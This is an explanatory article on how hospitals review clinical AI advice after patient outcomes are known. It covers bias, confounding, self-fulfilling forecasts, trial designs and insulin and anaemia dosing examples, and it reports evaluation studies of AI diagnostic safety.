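# Reviewing clinical AI after the outcome is known: outcome comparison and case discussion in chronic-disease care and multidisciplinary boards

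## What it means to review clinical AI after the outcome is known

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) software to estimate a patient's risks, read images and recommend treatment. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) cites a recent American Medical Association study in which two thirds of health care professionals reported using AI in their work, and many wanted more oversight of it. A clinician can check each piece of advice before acting on it. In retrospective review, a team examines the advice and what clinicians did with it weeks or months later, when the team knows how the patient fared.

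Some retrospective reviews are outcome comparisons, in which analysts compare a group of AI suggestions with the patients' later health outcomes. Others are case discussions, in which a team talks through one patient's case in a structured way, including what the AI suggested and what the staff did. Hospitals held such discussions long before AI. The most familiar example is the morbidity and mortality (M&M) conference, where clinicians review deaths and complications to learn from them.

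### One dose change, from suggestion to discussion

In this invented example, a woman of 61 with type 2 diabetes injects 20 units of long-acting insulin every evening. Her HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly the past two to three months, is 8.6%, and her target is 7.5%. In March a dosing tool processes her home glucose readings and suggests 24 units. Her doctor can accept the suggestion, edit it, or override it, which means deciding not to follow it. The doctor knows that the patient sometimes skips dinner, which isn't in the tool's data, and prescribes 22 units with a one-line note explaining why.

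In April a routine test shows that the patient's kidneys have weakened. Weak kidneys clear insulin more slowly, so low blood glucose becomes more likely, but nobody changes the dose. One night in May her glucose falls so far that her husband calls an ambulance. She recovers. In June her HbA1c comes back at 7.6%, and in July the clinic team discusses the case.

*From model failure to system harm* recommends that organisations monitor AI by linking its outputs to the actions that followed and to patient outcomes, and this patient's file makes that possible. But the file cannot show the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to her on 24 units, or on 20. Nobody can observe that outcome, which limits what the team can infer about the tool from her result.

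When a Singapore service introduced an AI tool that advised on insulin doses, some clinicians were concerned that its recommended doses occasionally contradicted their own judgement (Shao, Scheideman and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*).

### Approval at the point of care, and its critics

Regulators have mostly relied on review before the outcome is known. As Toro-Tobon (2026) points out in *Clinician in the loop*, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them, an arrangement usually called "human in the loop". Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, users should be able to accept, disregard, override or reverse a system's output. They should also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's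 suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023) doubted in *Reflection Machines* that people could keep this up. They feared that as attention waned, the human would end up providing "stamps of approval" without real reflection. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues make a similar complaint in a Lancet viewpoint, excerpted by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *Who's really in the loop?*, where they call human-in-the-loop oversight "symbolic reassurance". They argue that clinicians' working conditions don't give them room to question what the software produces. They also argue that some harms fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and that a single reviewer, whom the usual model treats as neutral, will not detect them. A doctor who approves one dose for one patient cannot see such a pattern, but an outcome comparison across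 many patients might reveal it.

Toro-Tobon and his co-authors start with a thyroid scan showing a nodule that an endocrinologist judges to be a benign cyst but an AI tool flags as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to needless and harmful care. Overriding it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and it exposes the doctor to liability if the tool turns out to be right. Because overriding takes extra work, a tired doctor has a reason to agree with the tool that is unrelated to the nodule.

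Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out four conditions for real oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists them as knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and a practical ability to intervene. Their technical names, which Yu (2026) repeats in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, are epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* uses the term "oversight asymmetry" for the mismatch that arises when a hospital gives someone the duty to check without matching means to do it.

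Much of this is argument, but *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes, second-hand, a randomised study published in npj Digital Medicine. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped to classify heart sounds, then cut its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only one physician in eight mentioned the decline unprompted, and no more than 37.5% did so when asked directly. Requiring one group to form its own view before seeing the AI's answer, a popular remedy, did not help. That group scored 52% in the last block, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few systems in practice fail so abruptly. It shows that physicians can miss a failing tool, but not how often they do so in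 a clinic. There is little evidence from everyday hospital work, so *Redefining intelligence* relies on studies from predictive policing and criminal justice, in which human supervisors rarely exercised their own judgement.

Some critics do not want clinicians to override AI more often. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities? (2026)* cites studies in which AI alone outperformed people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, but it acknowledges that these tasks do not cover the breadth of clinical practice. If the finding applies even partly to clinical practice, some overrides make care worse, and a high override rate does not prove good oversight.

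### What changes when the judgement comes later

The July meeting satisfies some of the four conditions better than the March appointment did, and one much worse. The team knows more, because it has the ambulance report and the June blood test and can look up other patients who received similar advice. It has an hour instead of a few minutes. It may also have more authority, if the clinic lets it change the tool's settings or switch the tool off. But it can no longer intervene in what happened that night in May.

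For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reserves after-the-fact audit mainly for administrative tasks and recommends stronger control beforehand where the AI affects diagnosis or treatment. Shao and colleagues are more permissive, proposing a two-tier system for diabetes care in which high-confidence recommendations go through automatically and are logged for audit, while a clinician examines only the low-confidence or novel cases. If a clinic used this system for insulin dosing, which is plainly treatment, no clinician would look at a high-confidence suggestion until the audit. The audit would therefore matter much more than a second look at decisions a doctor had already approved.

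Two similar arrangements are easy to confuse with retrospective review. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, use "human on the loop" for software that starts an action by itself, with staff checking afterwards. Staff may check soon after the action, when they can still correct an error and nobody yet knows the patient's outcome. The other arrangement is silent deployment, in which the AI runs on current patients and the hospital records its output, but the people treating those patients never see it. Analysts can later compare the output with what happened, knowing that the advice did not influence the care.

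### Two settings: the clinic and the board

Chronic-disease care consists of small decisions that clinicians repeat and revise. Diabetes suits outcome comparison in one respect, because clinicians can track HbA1c, the share of the day that glucose stays within its target range, and the rate of dangerous lows. Shao and colleagues think these numbers allow rigorous measurement of how an AI system affects a patient's glucose control. But it is hard to tie a number to a particular decision. Between March and June the dosing tool might have issued half a dozen further suggestions, and the June HbA1c reflects all of them, along with missed meals and forgotten injections. Damage to the eyes or kidneys takes years to appear.

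A multidisciplinary board is a regular meeting where several specialties agree on a treatment recommendation for each patient. The cancer version, the tumour board, may bring together surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists to recommend, for example, whether to operate first or begin with chemotherapy. Unlike a dose of insulin, an operation cannot be adjusted a month later. Recurrence or survival may take years to establish, and by then the guidelines and the software may both have changed. Because the recommendation is collective, a later reviewer cannot tell whether the AI's suggestion influenced it, or whether anyone looked at the suggestion, unless someone writes this down. Boards, as much as clinics, need the details that *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* asks institutions to specify: who reviews AI-mediated decisions, when, with what information and authority,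 and how they document the review.

Concordance is the easiest figure to produce in both settings, but it is also easy to misread. It measures the share of cases in which the AI's suggestion matches the clinicians' decision. Poursoltan and colleagues observe that clinicians may agree closely with an AI because they rely appropriately on a good tool or because they rely too much on a poor one, and that they may edit AI-drafted text lightly because the draft is accurate or because they read it carelessly.

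### Three questions about one decision

A review that asks only whether "the AI got it right" runs together matters that need separate answers:

- Was the suggestion sound on the information then available?
- Was the clinician's response sound?
- Did the patient do well?

To judge the suggestion of 24 units for the woman with diabetes, the team needs the glucose readings from March and has to leave out the kidney test from April. On those readings, 24 units may have been reasonable, though it is fair to ask whether a tool with no data on missed meals should be designed to propose such an increase at all. The doctor based her edit on information the tool lacked, so the edit may have been sound even if skipped dinners had nothing to do with the emergency. The patient's average glucose improved, but she also needed an ambulance, so the team has to decide what "well" means before it can say whether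 she did well.

Reviewers of older software already make part of this separation. The evidence comes from studies of the medication alerts that appear when a doctor orders a drug, not from studies of AI advice. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) assessed both whether alerts were clinically appropriate and how physicians responded to them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, from two Saudi hospitals, uses separate criteria for whether the system should have displayed an alert and whether the physician should have overridden it. In the studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, physicians, pharmacists and nurses checked the reason for each override, such as "patient has already tolerated", against guidelines and the patient's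 chart.

In adjudication, one or more reviewers judge, under stated rules, whether a suggestion or decision was right. This matters because when software and staff disagree, either could be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which generative AI extracted hospital quality measures from records. Nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the human abstractors turned out to be human errors.

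An illustrative case from Haselager and colleagues shows how far the answers can differ. A man of 40 has had low back pain for over a year. The pain spreads to both legs after he walks 500 metres and eases with rest, and he tends to lean forward. A decision tool, built on patient questionnaires and results one year after treatment, estimates his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%. The surgeon sends him to a programme of physical and psychological therapy, but the pain persists. A physiotherapist there suspects spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, and a scan confirms it. Three months after an operation, he has no symptoms.

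He did well in the end, after a detour. The surgeon's response can be criticized because signs of stenosis were present at the first consultation. The tool is harder to judge. An estimate of 28% implies that some patients will benefit, so his recovery alone does not refute it. However, Haselager and colleagues think the low figure made the surgeon less aware of the symptoms.

An attribution is a judgement about what or who caused a good or bad result, and a team can make several from one file. In July, one colleague might blame the tool for pushing the insulin dose up, while another credits the doctor's edit with preventing something worse. A third might point to the kidney result. Adding more patients helps only if the groups being compared are alike. If doctors mostly override the AI for their frailest patients, those patients will do worse whether or not the overrides were sound. Statisticians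 call this confounding by indication, a false association that arises because the patients who received one treatment already differed from those who received another.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Everyone at the July meeting knows about the ambulance. This knowledge is useful because it prompts the team to reread the file, where they find a kidney result that nobody acted on. It can also distort their judgement of the March decision in two ways.

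Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more predictable than it was. Suppose a careful doctor in March would have put a patient's chance of severe low blood sugar over the next three months at 3 in 100. A colleague who reads the file in July, knowing that it happened and seeing the skipped dinners and weak kidneys together, feels the chance must have been more like 1 in 5.

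Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, even though the information available at the time was the same. Another colleague accepts the figure of 3 in 100 and agrees that nobody could have foreseen the emergency, but he still marks the decision as poor. He would have marked it as good if he had read an identical file without the ambulance. A risk estimate written down in March would reveal the hindsight bias but would not reduce the outcome bias. Outcome bias can also make a bad decision look good. If a reckless dose happens to do no harm, the team may praise both the tool and the doctor who accepted its advice.

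The man with back pain poses the same difficulty for reviewers. After the scan, his leaning posture and trouble walking look like textbook signs of stenosis. But the surgeon saw those signs before anyone had ordered the scan, and according to Haselager and colleagues, 85–90% of patients with chronic low back pain have no known cause for their pain. A reviewer who wants to fault the surgeon has to show how strongly the signs suggested stenosis at the time.

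## What a patient's outcome can and cannot show about an AI suggestion

Even a team free of hindsight bias and outcome bias would have trouble judging an AI suggestion by the patient's outcome, because recovery also depends on the illness, later care and luck. How much the team can learn from outcomes depends on how many cases it has, how clinicians chose each patient's treatment, and whether the advice affected those outcomes.

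### Eight combinations

An AI suggestion is either sound or unsound given the information available when the system made it. The clinician follows or overrides it, and the patient does well or badly. That makes eight combinations, not counting edits that fall between following and overriding, such as the 22 units in the insulin example.

| Suggestion | Clinician's response | Patient's outcome | What the outcome hides |
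|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Followed | Good | The patient might have recovered on any reasonable treatment, so the tool may get credit it did not earn. |
| Sound | Followed | Bad | The advice looks like an error, though the alternative might have been worse. |
| Sound | Overridden | Good | The override looks wise, though the patient might have done as well on the AI's advice. |
| Sound | Overridden | Bad | The AI seems to have had the answer, though its advice might have failed too. |
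| Unsound | Followed | Good | The error leaves no trace, and nobody has a reason to open the file. |
| Unsound | Followed | Bad | The tool looks guilty, though the harm may have had another cause. |
| Unsound | Overridden | Good | The clinician seems to have averted harm, though the patient might have escaped it anyway. |
| Unsound | Overridden | Bad | The AI looks right in retrospect, though its advice might have done as much damage or more. |

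A complete file contains the clinician's response and the outcome, but the team still has to determine whether the AI's suggestion was sound. A patient can do badly after the clinician follows either a sound suggestion or an unsound one, so the team has to examine the suggestion itself.

Even if the team knew that a suggestion was sound, it could not tell whether the suggestion helped, because it cannot observe what would have happened otherwise. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. When the AI and the clinician favour different treatments, there are four types of patient: those who would do well on either treatment, on neither, only on the AI's choice, or only on the clinician's. If a woman recovers after her doctor follows the AI, the team cannot tell from her file whether she would have recovered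 on either treatment or only on the AI's choice.

### How far one bad outcome should move a reviewer

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether an AI suggestion was sound. Suppose, using invented figures, that sound suggestions for some condition end badly 30% of the time and unsound ones 50% of the time. Before looking at the outcome, the team thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular suggestion was unsound. A bad outcome raises that chance to only about 16%.

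Out of 1,000 such suggestions, 900 are sound, and 270 of those are followed by a bad outcome. The other 100 are unsound, and 50 of those are followed by a bad outcome. Of the 320 patients who do badly, 50 had an unsound suggestion, so a bad outcome raises the probability that the suggestion was unsound from 10% to about 16%. A good outcome lowers it to about 7%, since 50 of the 680 patients who do well had an unsound suggestion.

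With the same figures, reviewers who discuss only bad outcomes would open 320 files, and in 270 of them the suggestion was sound. They would miss half of the tool's errors because they would never open the files of the 50 patients who did well despite an unsound suggestion.

This calculation depends on the ratio between the two failure rates, not on the severity of the outcome. If a certain complication follows 1% of sound suggestions and 20% of unsound ones, a single case raises a 10% suspicion that the suggestion was unsound to about 69%. Teams are therefore right to take some rare events more seriously than common ones, provided that those events really are much rarer after sound advice than after unsound advice.

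Results from several patients can also be combined. If the tool applies one rule to many similar patients and the team initially sees a 10% chance that the rule is wrong, five bad outcomes in a row raise that chance to about 59% at the original rates of 30% and 50%. This assumes that one patient's result does not affect another's, and that nobody picked the five patients because they had done badly.

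The team rarely knows either rate. It might take the failure rate of sound treatment from published trials, but it would struggle to find a comparable group of patients who had received unsound advice.

### Confounding by indication

An outcome comparison uses many cases instead of one, but confounding by indication can make a useless tool look valuable. In another invented example, clinicians followed 120 of 200 AI suggestions and overrode 80. They mostly followed the AI for low-risk patients and overrode it for high-risk ones. Good outcomes occurred in 80% of low-risk patients and 40% of high-risk patients, whether or not clinicians followed the AI.

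| | AI followed | AI overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients with a good outcome | 80 of 100 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| High-risk patients with a good outcome | 8 of 20 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| All patients with a good outcome | 88 of 120 (73%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |

Following the AI made no difference to anyone. The bottom row shows a gap of 23 percentage points only because 83% of the patients in the first column were low-risk, compared with 25% in the second. Reporting that row alone would make the gap look like a benefit of the AI.

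The same useless tool would instead appear harmful if clinicians overrode it mainly for healthy patients, whom they thought it was overtreating. More data would not correct the error. With 20,000 suggestions divided in the same proportions, the false gap would still be 23 points, and it would look more statistically certain.

Separating low-risk from high-risk patients removes the error here because the table records risk. In a real clinic, a doctor may override a suggestion because the patient looks frail or seems confused about her tablets, and may not record either observation.

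### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over this kind of inference began in intensive care. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a system on past records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system suggested doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They used reinforcement learning, which searches for the sequence of actions that earns the highest reward, and the reward depended on survival. In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses that matched the system's suggestions without ever having seen them.

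Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations does not prove that the recommendations were good, because a worthless rule could produce the same pattern. Software that always recommended no vasopressor would match doctors' doses in patients whose blood pressure holds up without drugs, and those patients die less often than the ones who need large doses. Komorowski and colleagues also reweighted past cases to estimate how patients would have fared under the system's policy. That method assumes that the records contain whatever influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival.

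In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, asked whether such systems have access to all the variables that influence clinicians' decisions, and how much data bears on the new policy. Treating sepsis takes a series of decisions, and a patient's record is most informative when the doctor's choices agree with the system's at each one. If they agree half the time, only 1 patient in 32 matches through five decisions, and about 1 in 1,000 through ten. A database of many thousands of patients can therefore contain only a small number whose records are useful for evaluating the policy.

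In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) looked at what the system suggested for individual patients and questioned whether the treatment made clinical sense, regardless of the averages.

In later work on the system, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazardous dosing scenarios in advance and counted how often each occurred in the system's suggestions and in human clinicians' decisions. Three of the four were less common in the system's suggestions, and the team then retrained it with a penalty for unsafe doses. This kind of check avoids the problem of comparing unlike patients because it judges each dose against a stated rule, but it cannot show that patients would live longer if doctors used the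 system.

### How many cases a meeting would need

Suppose a tumour board somehow had two groups of patients who were alike in every respect except that the board had followed the AI for one group and overridden it for the other. Good outcomes occur in 70% of one group and 60% of the other, a difference that any patient would care about. To have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, the board needs this many cases in each group:

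n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ (0.70 − 0.60)² ≈ 350

The first bracket reflects the significance level and the power. The second measures how much outcomes vary by chance within the two groups, and the last is the difference the board hopes to detect. Two groups of 350 make 700 cases, and a board that discusses ten cases a month would need nearly six years to collect them.

The comparison needs the fewest cases when the two groups are equal in size. If the board follows the AI for 80% of patients, it needs about 1,150 cases, or nine and a half years, because overrides accumulate slowly. A smaller difference takes even longer to detect. To distinguish 70% from 65%, the board needs almost 1,400 cases per group, which would take about 23 years. By then, the tool and standard of care used in the early cases would no longer exist.

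A single board therefore can't expect to detect a moderate difference in outcomes from its own cases. Several hospitals could pool their cases, or the board could choose a measure it can count sooner and more often than survival. Diabetes clinics have more patients and quicker measures, and the next section describes their comparisons.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

A patient's outcome may depend on what the AI predicted, because hospitals buy prediction tools so that clinicians will act on them. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) pointed out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the outcomes in the data may change as users respond to a model's predictions.

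*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when patients with sepsis are likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model flags 100 patients who each have a 40% risk without treatment, and that treatment halves the risk. Twenty develop low blood pressure instead of 40. A reviewer who compares warnings with events counts 80 false alarms, although 20 of those patients avoided low blood pressure because the warning led to treatment, and concludes that the model exaggerates risk. More effective treatment would make the model look even less accurate. The hospital might then switch off a useful warning or recalibrate it to give lower estimates, so that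 staff respond less often.

Logan Ellis and colleagues showed a related effect with records from King's College Hospital in London. They compared how well haemoglobin and age, each alone, predicted death within 24 hours. Low haemoglobin can be a sign of bleeding, which doctors can treat, but it predicted death no better than chance. Age was a far better predictor, though doctors can't treat it. The researchers argue that successful treatment had weakened the link between low haemoglobin and death. Their comparison was deliberately simple and cannot exclude other explanations, such as that many people live with mild anaemia for years. Still, it shows why ranking risk factors by predictive accuracy is a poor guide to which patient a doctor should see first. The researchers give the example of a clinician called about an anaemic patient, who should not go to the oldest person on the ward instead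 just because age predicts death better.

A forecast can also bring about the result it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that helps to decide who receives ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their illustration, the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives 9% to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient does not get ECMO and dies. When developers retrain the model on such cases, its estimate for these patients falls to 0%. ECMO may have since improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital cannot find out because it no longer offers them the treatment.

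van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. In their main example, which is hypothetical, a medical centre has been giving palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and from then on it treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better forecast. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

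The usual check would not reveal the mistake. It measures discrimination, a model's ability to rank patients correctly, by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If the two kinds of tumour are equally common and everyone receives radiotherapy, suppose that 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. The AUC is then 0.65. If the patients with fast-growing tumours don't receive radiotherapy, their survival drops to 25% and the AUC rises to 0.73, so the model appears to have improved even though more patients die.

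A rise in AUC can mean that patients did worse or better under the new policy, depending on how the hospital treated them before. In the radiotherapy example, everyone had received treatment, so the new policy could affect only the patients with a poor forecast, and the AUC rose because they did worse. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and then began to treat patients with a good forecast, a rise would mean that those patients were doing better. The proof assumes one yes-or-no patient characteristic, one treatment that everyone or no one received beforehand, and an unchanged mix of patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues propose this reading of the AUC for working out afterwards whether a model that a hospital adopted without proper testing may have done harm, but they do not recommend it as a routine way to evaluate new models.

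They also prove that, in this same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not helped anyone. A model is well calibrated if its predicted rates match the actual rates, so that about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk have the event. If treatment had changed for some group and the treatment worked, that group's outcomes would have moved away from the forecast. So if the forecasts stay accurate, either treatment did not change or it changed only for patients to whom it made no difference.

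A tumour board could easily miss a forecast's effect on the outcome it predicts. Suppose software predicts that a patient is unlikely to survive a year, the board recommends comfort care, and she dies in eight months. The forecast looks correct in retrospect, but to judge it, the board has to ask whether it influenced the recommendation and whether she might have lived longer with active treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how consistently clinicians act on a model's recommendations. If they almost always act and the predicted events don't occur, the model may look inaccurate because their actions prevented those events. That explanation is much less plausible if clinicians ignore most warnings.

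### Harmful steps on the way to a correct diagnosis

Because a good outcome can hide an unsound suggestion, reviewers can try to grade each suggestion separately. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, presenting 300 cases to AI systems in stages: 96 heart patients from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV, a US database of hospital records, and 108 teaching cases from a public test set called ASCENT. At each stage, a system received only the test results and other objective evidence available by then, and had to propose tests, treatment and what to do with the patient next. It never saw the real clinicians' opinions. Seven systems were tested on the Chinese cases and four on the others, and none of their output was used in patient care.

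The reviewers rated each decision for clinical validity, from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable), and for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Potential harm meant harm that could foreseeably have followed from adopting the advice. A language model graded every decision, and physicians' ratings of a sample of 300 complete case histories, containing 1,372 decisions, were used to correct the model's rates. Three annotators from a pool of ten with clinical backgrounds independently scored each sampled decision, and senior physicians settled wide disagreements.

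Of the Chinese case histories that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% (95% interval 42.9% to 66.9%) included at least one earlier decision with moderate or severe potential harm, and 24.8% included a clinically unacceptable one. The share with a potentially harmful decision was 76.2% for the US cases and 39.6% for the teaching cases. The strongest commercial system in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those cases included a potentially harmful decision. The systems ranked differently on diagnosis than on safety. The most common failure was omitting something urgent. The share of decisions with potential harm rose from 23% at admission to 29% at the last checkpoint before discharge.

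These percentages don't measure how often patients were injured, because a doctor might have rejected the advice or the patient might have come through unharmed. Chen and colleagues cite a deployment in African primary care where the danger was more immediate, because 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation.

The ratings are also limited because clinicians disagree about harm. In a pilot, all ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether a decision was potentially harmful was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model marked 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, while the physicians marked 23.5%. The raters also knew the final diagnosis. Because this invites hindsight bias, Chen and colleagues withheld the evidence that came after each decision and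 instructed the language model not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it. Whether such instructions work is discussed in the later sections on bias. The finding that correct diagnoses often conceal risky steps seems secure because it appeared in all three sets of cases, but the exact percentages depend on whose idea of harm the raters apply.

A second experiment tested what happens after someone catches the error. The researchers took 150 first errors and reran the next two stages with different kinds of feedback. When the system was told only that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider, the error was gone at the next stage in 24.8% of cases. When it was told what the problem was, what the right action was and why, the error was gone in 73.6%. But a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem followed 30.2% of the explained corrections,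 compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. A review that checks only whether the original error is gone would count many of those cases as repaired.

### Designs that can isolate an effect

Grading suggestions one by one can show whether they were defensible, but researchers need a fair comparison to learn whether using the AI improves health. Randomly assigning patients to care with or without AI support provides one, because it spreads low-risk and high-risk patients about evenly between the groups, even when their risk is unrecorded. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a cluster randomised trial, in which some caregivers have access to the model and others do not. A doctor who has used the tool for one patient may apply what they learned to the next, so it makes sense to randomise doctors or whole wards. This requires a larger trial, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar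 results.

Logan Ellis and colleagues describe two randomised trials of pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury. With alerts, clinicians in one trial used the recommended set of kidney treatments more often, and clinicians in the other stopped more drugs that can damage the kidneys. Neither trial found that patients benefited. In the first, mortality at non-teaching hospitals was 15.6% with alerts and 8.6% without, though this subgroup result calls for caution. An audit that counted only how often staff followed the alerts would have reported a success, so checking patients' outcomes as well is worth the effort.

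Trials also have limits. Balcarcel and colleagues note that trials are costly and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date, and that results from one hospital may not hold in another. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, only a handful of cluster trials or stepped-wedge trials, in which sites adopt a tool one after another, provide rigorous evidence. Many hospitals compare results before and after they introduce a tool, but a general improvement in care can then look like an effect of the software. The comparison can also mislead when a hospital buys the tool after an unusually bad year, since the next year would probably have been better anyway. A trial measures the average effect of having the tool, so its result doesn't show whether the suggestion in a particular patient's file was sound.

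In a silent deployment, clinicians never see the model's output, so a warning cannot prevent the event it predicts and a pessimistic forecast cannot fulfil itself. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend silent deployment for measuring a model's accuracy on local patients, checking whether it works equally well for different groups, and estimating how many alerts staff would face. They add that it cannot show whether acting on the output improves outcomes. It also doesn't remove the effect of other care. If nurses already respond to an older warning system, the patients they rescue will still look like false alarms for the new one. Silent deployment shows even less about treatment suggestions. A silent trial of an insulin tool would record what happened on the doctor's dose, not what would have happened on the tool's dose.

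A hospital that cannot randomise can sometimes use a comparison that approximates randomisation. Poursoltan and colleagues mention staggered introduction, where departments that start using the AI later serve as controls for those that start earlier, and regression discontinuity. In regression discontinuity, analysts compare patients whose risk scores fall just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the alert. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, and the comparison fails if staff treat patients differently at that score for some other reason.

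The remaining option is to adjust ordinary records statistically. One common method, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their type. In the example of 200 suggestions, clinicians followed the AI for only 20 of the 80 high-risk patients, so each of those 20 counts four times. They followed it for 100 of the 120 low-risk patients, so each of those 100 counts 1.2 times. Weighting the overridden suggestions the same way gives both groups good outcomes in 64% of cases and removes the false advantage of 23 points.

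The calculation depends on assumptions that analysts should state. Every type of patient must include some for whom clinicians followed the AI and some for whom they overrode it. If clinicians had overridden it for all 80 high-risk patients, there would be no high-risk patients in the "followed" group to give extra weight to. "Following" must also mean the same thing throughout, which is hard to ensure when doctors edit doses. Most importantly, the records must contain everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and the outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold.

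In chronic disease, each decision affects the next. A dose of insulin in March alters the glucose readings in April, which shape both the tool's next suggestion and the doctor's willingness to follow it. Simply adjusting for the April readings would remove part of the March dose's effect. Statisticians call this time-dependent confounding, and they have methods for it, such as marginal structural models, which apply weights at every step. These methods still require the reasons for each decision. In the insulin example, only the doctor's one-line note explains the 22 units, so if the analysts extract only doses and blood tests, weighting cannot account for that reason.

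## Outcome comparisons in chronic disease

Dialysis clinics are unusually well placed to compare AI advice with patients' results. Patients usually come three times a week, staff test their blood at least monthly, and nurses often give the anaemia drugs, so the records show what each patient received. Diabetes clinics have equally good measurements but know less about what patients take at home. Primary care has far more patients, but many of them would recover on any treatment.

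### Anaemia dosing in dialysis clinics

Failing kidneys make too little of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, so people on dialysis often become anaemic. Doctors treat them with iron and with erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs), which act like the hormone. Too low a dose leaves haemoglobin below the target range, while too high a dose can push it above the range, and patients on high doses have more strokes and blood clots.

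Fresenius Medical Care, which runs dialysis clinics, developed software called the Anemia Control Model (ACM) to suggest doses of ESA and iron. Each month, a neural network trained on past patients' records simulates how a patient's haemoglobin would respond to different doses. The software scores each simulated result against clinical targets and suggests the dose with the highest score, which the doctor can accept or reject. More than 100 dialysis centres have used ACM since 2013, according to *Transforming nephrology through artificial intelligence*.

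In an early study of ACM, Barbieri and colleagues (2016) compared a year of ordinary care with the following year, when doctors saw the software's suggestions. The study covered 752 patients at three clinics in different countries. The share of haemoglobin measurements within the target range rose from 70.6% to 76.6%, and the median dose of darbepoetin, an ESA, fell by about a quarter. When doctors had followed the software's suggestions, 83.2% of measurements were within the target range.

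The 83.2% figure is the weakest evidence for the software, though it looks like the strongest, because it is again subject to confounding by indication. Doctors have the most reason to reject a suggestion when a patient is bleeding or has an infection, and haemoglobin is hard to control in such patients on any dose. They have the least reason to reject one when the patient is stable and the software proposes no change. If doctors carried out the suggestions for half of the measurements, the other half would have been on target about 70% of the time, almost exactly as often as in the year before. Either the software helped only when doctors used it, or doctors rejected its advice mainly for patients who were difficult to treat.

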